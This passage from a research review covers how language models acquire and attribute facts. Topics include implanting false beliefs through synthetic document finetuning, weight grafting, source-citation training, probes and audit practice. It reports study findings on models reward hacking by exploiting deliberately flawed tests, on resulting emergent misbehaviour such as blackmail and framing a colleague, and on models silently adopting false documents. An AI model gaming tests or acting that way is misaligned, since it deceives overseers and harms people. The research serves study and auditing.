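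A large shift in the kind of text, rather than falsehood, could explain at least part of the loss. Training on genuine mathematics problems reduced the gap to 0.75, about as much as SDF did, while training on ordinary conversations left it at 0.88 or 0.89. In the same test, related beliefs did not always change with the implanted one. In the larger model, the score for a false claim about baking rose by 0.38, while the average score for its likely consequences fell by 0.02. This is weak evidence against the broad effects that Slocum and colleagues found, because the test used 20 statements about consequences and a model much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, but it suggests that those effects are not automatic.

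### Grafting beliefs across checkpoints

Nutter and colleagues suspect that SDF does this damage by interfering with *post-training*, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant. Adding the documents before post-training would avoid this, but then a developer would have to repeat post-training for every experiment. Their alternative, *grafting*, starts by fine-tuning the base model on the documents and recording the change in its weights, Δ. It then adds that change to the finished assistant:

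grafted weights = W_post + Δ = W_base + Δ + (W_post − W_base)

W_base and W_post are the weights before and after post-training. The right-hand side, which shows the reasoning behind the method, starts from the base model, adds what the model learned from the documents, and then adds the changes that post-training originally made. The result is an approximation, because if the documents had come first, post-training would have started from different weights and might have made different changes.

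The researchers tested grafting with five false claims in Qwen3-14B. The table gives average scores out of 100. To measure how consistent the model's preferences were, they asked it to choose between two items at a time from a set of 500. A score of 0 means its choices were no more consistent than coin tosses, and 100 means it always chose the same item from a given pair.

| Version | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Gap between real and made-up entities | Consistency of preferences |
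|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the assistant | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The third row is the fairest comparison with grafting, because the two versions believed the false claims about equally. Grafting reduced general ability by less than a point, while SDF on the assistant reduced it by more than 12 points. Grafting also preserved much more of the gap between real and made-up entities. Both methods used the same documents and claims, so the stage at which a model learns from a document can matter, as well as the use of fine-tuning.

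Grafting did not give the same result as post-training a model after it had seen the documents, however. In a separate experiment on animal welfare, Nutter and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the documents and then applied their own post-training. This model's average probability for made-up entities was only 5 points higher than that of a comparable model that had never seen the documents. The probability was 50% in the grafted model and 61% after SDF on the assistant. Their post-training used 200,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use, so the comparison may not apply to full-scale assistants.

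Grafted beliefs can also have less influence on behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the invented entities in the documents slightly more often after grafting than after ordinary SDF (97.8% compared with 94.8%). But it scored only 42.5 out of 100 on the intended behaviours, compared with 74.6 after ordinary SDF and 27.2 before any training. Further training on example conversations almost closed this gap.

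### A belief that did not guide later learning

Genuine knowledge can also affect what a model learns next, which the tests of belief depth do not measure. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied this effect using *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can also begin to misbehave in unrelated situations, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior.

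Jose and Stastny tested whether SDF could have the same effect if used in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. In tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the trained model expressed this view when asked directly, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate.

They next used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that the model could earn rewards by cheating. They then scored it for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail or framing a colleague, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without any precaution, models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in separate runs. Models trained on the documents first scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the documents seemed to make the problem worse. When the training prompt described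 cheating as acceptable, the models cheated but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Here the prompt worked better than SDF, although SDF had produced more robust beliefs in the earlier comparison. The prompt had the advantage of being present throughout reinforcement learning, whereas training on the documents came before it. The documents may also have strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment by often discussing the two together.

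SDF did guide later learning when the model had no earlier association to overcome. In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model used consequence-based moral reasoning much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning alone had a comparable effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but, at this scale, may fail to replace an established one even when the model's answers suggest that it has. They tested one model in one training environment. Their documents also promoted a judgement about conduct, so the results might differ for plain factual claims.

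## What users and auditors can learn about where a fact came from

The route by which a model acquired a fact can help someone judge an answer only if they can identify that route. A user has the answer and any explanation that comes with it. An auditor may also have the model's weights, logs of its tool calls and records of its training.

### What the answer tells the user

When a document contradicts what a model knows, the user may never learn that the two disagreed. Luo and colleagues, who used a multiple-choice test to measure how often a false article changes a model's answer, also studied whether models report the conflict. They selected 86 of 150 exam questions for a test with more realistic tasks. Each selected question had a plausible wrong answer, and each of the five models answered it correctly in at least 80% of attempts without a document.

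Each document supported the wrong answer and was written as a casual social media post, an encyclopedia-style article or a formal paper. One set recommended the wrong emergency procedure for a stab wound to the chest. The models received each document with a low-stakes request, such as expanding someone's study notes, or a high-stakes one, such as updating an emergency department's protocol. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response carried out the request, pointed out the conflict, corrected the claim, and made clear which statements came from the document.

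The models mostly flagged conflicts that were easy to spot. All five models rated the plausibility of the encyclopedia-style articles from 0 to 3. In high-stakes tasks, the models flagged nearly all the conflicts in the least plausible articles but only about 25% of those in the most plausible.

The lack of a warning is therefore weak evidence that a document is right. Suppose 10 of 100 documents contain a highly plausible error, and a model flags a quarter of these errors and no correct documents. On average, 97.5 documents get no warning and 7.5 of them are wrong, so the lack of a warning lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to 7.7%. A warning is stronger evidence, but not proof, of an error, because the models occasionally flagged documents written to support the right answer.

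Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Higher stakes made only these two models less likely to do the task, and had little effect on how often any model flagged a conflict. The models separated a document's claims from their own knowledge less clearly when the document was more formal, so readers got the least help with the documents that looked most authoritative.

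In the multiple-choice test, which also used questions from two older benchmarks, the models wrote a short justification before choosing an answer. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict. The most common failure was *silent adoption*, in which a model follows the wrong document without mentioning the conflict. In *flagged adoption*, the model mentions the conflict but still gives the document's answer. Flagged adoption was most visible in Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B.

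The conflict appeared much more often in the reasoning of Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro than in their justifications for the user. Many chat services hide the reasoning, so their users would not see these warnings. Claude showed the opposite pattern, so someone monitoring only its reasoning would miss many conflicts that appeared in its justifications.

The models had no system prompt in these tests. An instruction to report conflicts might have improved the results, but it could not help when the document and the model's memory agree. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that in such cases the text of an answer cannot show which source the model used. Such agreement is common because search collections often overlap with pretraining data.

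### Asking the model which source it used

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?", then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. When the document gave France's capital, the models answered "Paris" and credited the document. When it gave Canada's capital instead, they still answered "Paris" but credited their own knowledge.

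A model could produce such a report by rereading the document after answering. To test this, the researchers altered the model's *cache*, the numbers it computes for each token and reuses later. After the model had answered, they removed or replaced the document's part of the cache. This never changed the report, even though the model could quote the replacement document.

They next took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the cached numbers for the question and answer from one run into the other. The report then always matched the run the numbers came from. The report therefore depends on something the model computed while answering, and is more than a guess based on rereading the document.

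These results do not show that the reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected report, so they could attribute any change to their intervention. They also could not tell whether the cached signal records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. A model that reports the document as its source for "Paris" might have given the same answer without it.

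The signal has some connection to which source the model uses. The researchers altered it in two of the models while they answered questions on which the document contradicted the model's memory. The models switched from the document's answer to their own in 51–71% of cases, and from their own to the document's in 73–85%, even though the prompt told them to do the opposite.

Self-reports may be less reliable in long conversations. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. The models identified the source of an item almost perfectly in single trials, but the pattern of their errors changed after a delay within a conversation. After corrective feedback, their confidence no longer matched their accuracy.

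### Detecting the source from internal activity

An auditor with access to the weights can look for the source without asking the model. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained linear probes on Wikipedia examples in which the model had only one source available, either its memory or the passage. If the model could recall a name without the passage, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to use its memory. Otherwise, they left the name in, so the model had to read it.

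The probes used the model's activity at the first token of the answer to distinguish answers drawn from memory from those read in the prompt, with an F1 score of 0.91–0.92, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used only the text scored 0.65–0.67, so differences in wording explain some of the probes' success but not most of it.

The probes might instead have learned to detect whether a fact is stored in the model, regardless of which source the model uses. To check, the researchers tested cases where the answer was both stored in the model and given in the passage. The probe classified 87.1% of these answers as coming from the passage, which it would not do if it only detected stored knowledge. Because nobody knows which source the model used in these cases, the result does not show how accurate the probe is.

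The probes did worse in situations more likely to mislead an auditor. The score fell to 0.72 when the passage contained the right answer in an unrelated context, and to 0.77–0.81 when the passage contradicted the model's memory. Each model also needs its own probe, and often a new one after further training.

Even a perfect probe would not identify every wrong answer. Brink and colleagues found that a model's error rate was up to about 70% higher when it relied on an irrelevant passage instead of its memory, and about 30% higher when it relied on memory even though the answer was in the passage. But many answers were wrong even when the model used the appropriate source.

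*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) raises another problem with this kind of research. Even if a signal predicts which source a model chooses, and altering the signal changes that choice, the unaltered model may not use the signal to choose.

### Traces of when a model learned a fact

A probe that detects when an answer comes from memory does not show how the fact got there. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's activity reveals when it learned something. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the people's names with random codes so that the model could not rely on knowledge from pretraining.

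A linear probe distinguished codes in the first set from codes in the sixth with more than 90% accuracy, even for codes it had not been trained on. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart. In a version with only two sets, the researchers trained the model itself to report which set a code came from. It was right 79.8% of the time on new codes, compared with 50% for guessing.

The signal reflects how recently and how much the model trained on something, so it does not directly identify the route by which the model learned it. Repeating an early set in training made its codes look like the most recent ones. After the model trained for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%.

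The probe was also much better at identifying when the model had learned about a person than when it had learned a particular fact. In one test, every person appeared in both of two sets, but with different questions in each. The probe correctly identified which set a question came from only about 60% of the time, and this weak signal disappeared after mixed training. An auditor trying to find where a model learned the Tarn Street Lace Museum's opening year would probably face this harder problem, because the museum's name could appear in both pretraining and fine-tuning data. All the sets in this experiment came from fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether a probe can distinguish fine-tuned facts from pretrained ones.

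Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can reveal what the training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, averaged the differences between the two versions' activations, and converted the result into words. For a model trained on false baking advice, the words included "culinary".

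An AI agent was given activity data from 33 models and asked to work out what each had trained on. Twenty of the models had learned false claims from synthetic documents. Using this data and up to five test prompts, the agent identified the general topic or aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to find, and the agent with the activity data reached at least the second-highest of five grades for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent that could only chat.

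The method depends on training data that keeps to one subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed the synthetic documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent's average score exceeded the grade for naming the topic. Slocum and colleagues used the same mixture to implant false claims that survived challenge, so the method may find little trace of a robust false belief. Training a model for general chat also left few or no traces. When the method works, it identifies a subject and sometimes a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

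### Training models to cite what they learned from

A developer can attach sources to facts during training rather than look for traces afterwards. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with 100,000 documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on all the documents, then taught it to cite identifiers using questions about only half of the documents.

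When they then asked about the other half, the model's first citation was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. Questions about two people with the same surname produced very different lists of documents, so the model was not simply matching surnames. To get this result, they had to put the identifier after every sentence, which increased the training text by about 80%. A single identifier at the end of each document worked poorly unless the model wrote out the rest of the document before citing it. The model also needed to see each document with its sentences in several orders.

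Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved from invented biographies to real documents, using titles as identifiers. The simpler of their two methods appends the title to the document's text. The other adds machine-written questions and answers that train the model to go from a title to its facts and from facts to the right title. The table shows the share of citations that supported the answer or matched the correct document. The first two columns of results are for Qwen2.5-7B.

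| Documents | Title after the text | Training in both directions | GPT-4.1, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Newly invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | not tested |

GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about scientific papers but did not cite a single correct paper. A model can therefore answer accurately without being able to name a source. Wikipedia articles are easier to cite because their titles usually name their subjects, so a model can often guess the title.

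A model may also be able to give a document's title when shown the full text, yet fail to cite it for an answer it has given. After repeated training on the invented documents, each followed by its title, the model named 74.6% of the titles when given a full document, but 6.0% when given only a question and its own answer. Training in both directions raised these figures to 95.2% and 54.2%, but required added text about seven times the length of the original documents.

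Even the better method gave wrong citations most of the time in the main tests. In both studies, software restricted the trained models to citing real documents, so a user would have to read the cited document to discover a mistake. A correct citation shows only that the document supports the answer. The model might have learned the fact from another document, or the cited document might be wrong.

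Source labels can also affect what a model learns. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model on statements that matched codes to famous people. Each statement carried one of two random tags, which indicated whether it agreed with or contradicted the questions and answers in the training data. In later training, the model learned somewhat more from new statements with the tag that had marked agreement than from those with the other tag, although nothing in the new data showed which tag to trust.

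Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that even a notice calling a document false did little to stop a model from learning a plausible claim. The difference may be that the tagged training data repeatedly showed the model which statements were useful for answering other questions. Just labeling a document with its source may not have the same effect.

### What an audit should do

Because neither a model's self-reports nor its internal activity reliably reveals how it acquired a fact, a developer should record the route when adding the fact. For fine-tuning, the record should include the training text and its source, since a model's answers depend heavily on how that text words the fact. For edits, it should include the method and how the developer grouped the edits, which determined how many edits a model could take before failing. For retrieval and tools, the system should save the retrieved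 passage or tool result, since models often stated wrong answers as fact when a tool returned only part of the data. The record should also include the system prompt, because instructions strongly affected how often models followed false documents.

Huang and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the models' training content. This summary does not link individual facts to documents, so it cannot replace these records.

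After every update to the weights, the auditor should retest a sample of facts the model already knew, because training can damage facts that the new data never mentions. The sample should include facts about subjects with names similar to the new ones, since these were damaged most in the experiment with invented places. A small sample can expose serious damage. If an update breaks 5% of the facts in a group, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one broken fact (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Measuring the size of the loss precisely takes many more questions.

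The auditor should also ask about each important fact in several wordings and in both directions, because models that answered one form of a question correctly often failed another. In the experiment with source tags, for example, the model did very poorly when the statements gave the person's name before the code. For fine-tuned facts, wordings that the training text did not use are the most informative. A few questions should require the fact as an intermediate step, since models that recalled nearly every new fact still failed most questions that chained two of them.

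Auditors need to test a system with tools using correct tool results, faulty results and no tool. The test without a tool shows whether having a faulty tool is worse than having none. The faulty results should include plausible false values and incomplete data that the tool reports as a success, because obvious errors and explicit failure messages misled models much less. For a system with retrieval, auditors can insert a document that argues for a plausible wrong answer, as Luo and colleagues did, then check whether the system's answer is correct and whether it mentions the conflict.

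Finally, the auditor has to check whether the fact is true, separately from whether the model keeps asserting it when challenged. Models kept asserting many false claims learned from synthetic documents, as they would genuine knowledge, and probes often classified those claims as true. The check needs a source independent of the one the model learned from.

### What an outsider cannot check

Someone who can only chat with a model can vary the wording and direction of questions, add a misleading document to the prompt, and compare answers with independent sources. If they saved earlier answers, they can also retest old facts after an update. But they don't know which facts the developer added, so they can't target the old facts most at risk.

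Testing a model with faulty tools requires control over what the tools return. Outsiders have this control when they build a system around a model and supply its tools. Users of a finished chatbot may be able to turn search off, but they usually cannot make it return a chosen false result.

An outsider who can download a model's weights can train probes and examine the model's activity. To look for traces of fine-tuning, they also need the weights from just before it, or at least from an earlier stage such as the base model. To train a probe that detects when the model learned something, they need examples whose place in training they already know. Without the weights or the training records, an outsider can measure how reliably a model answers a question but must rely on the developer to learn how the model acquired the fact.
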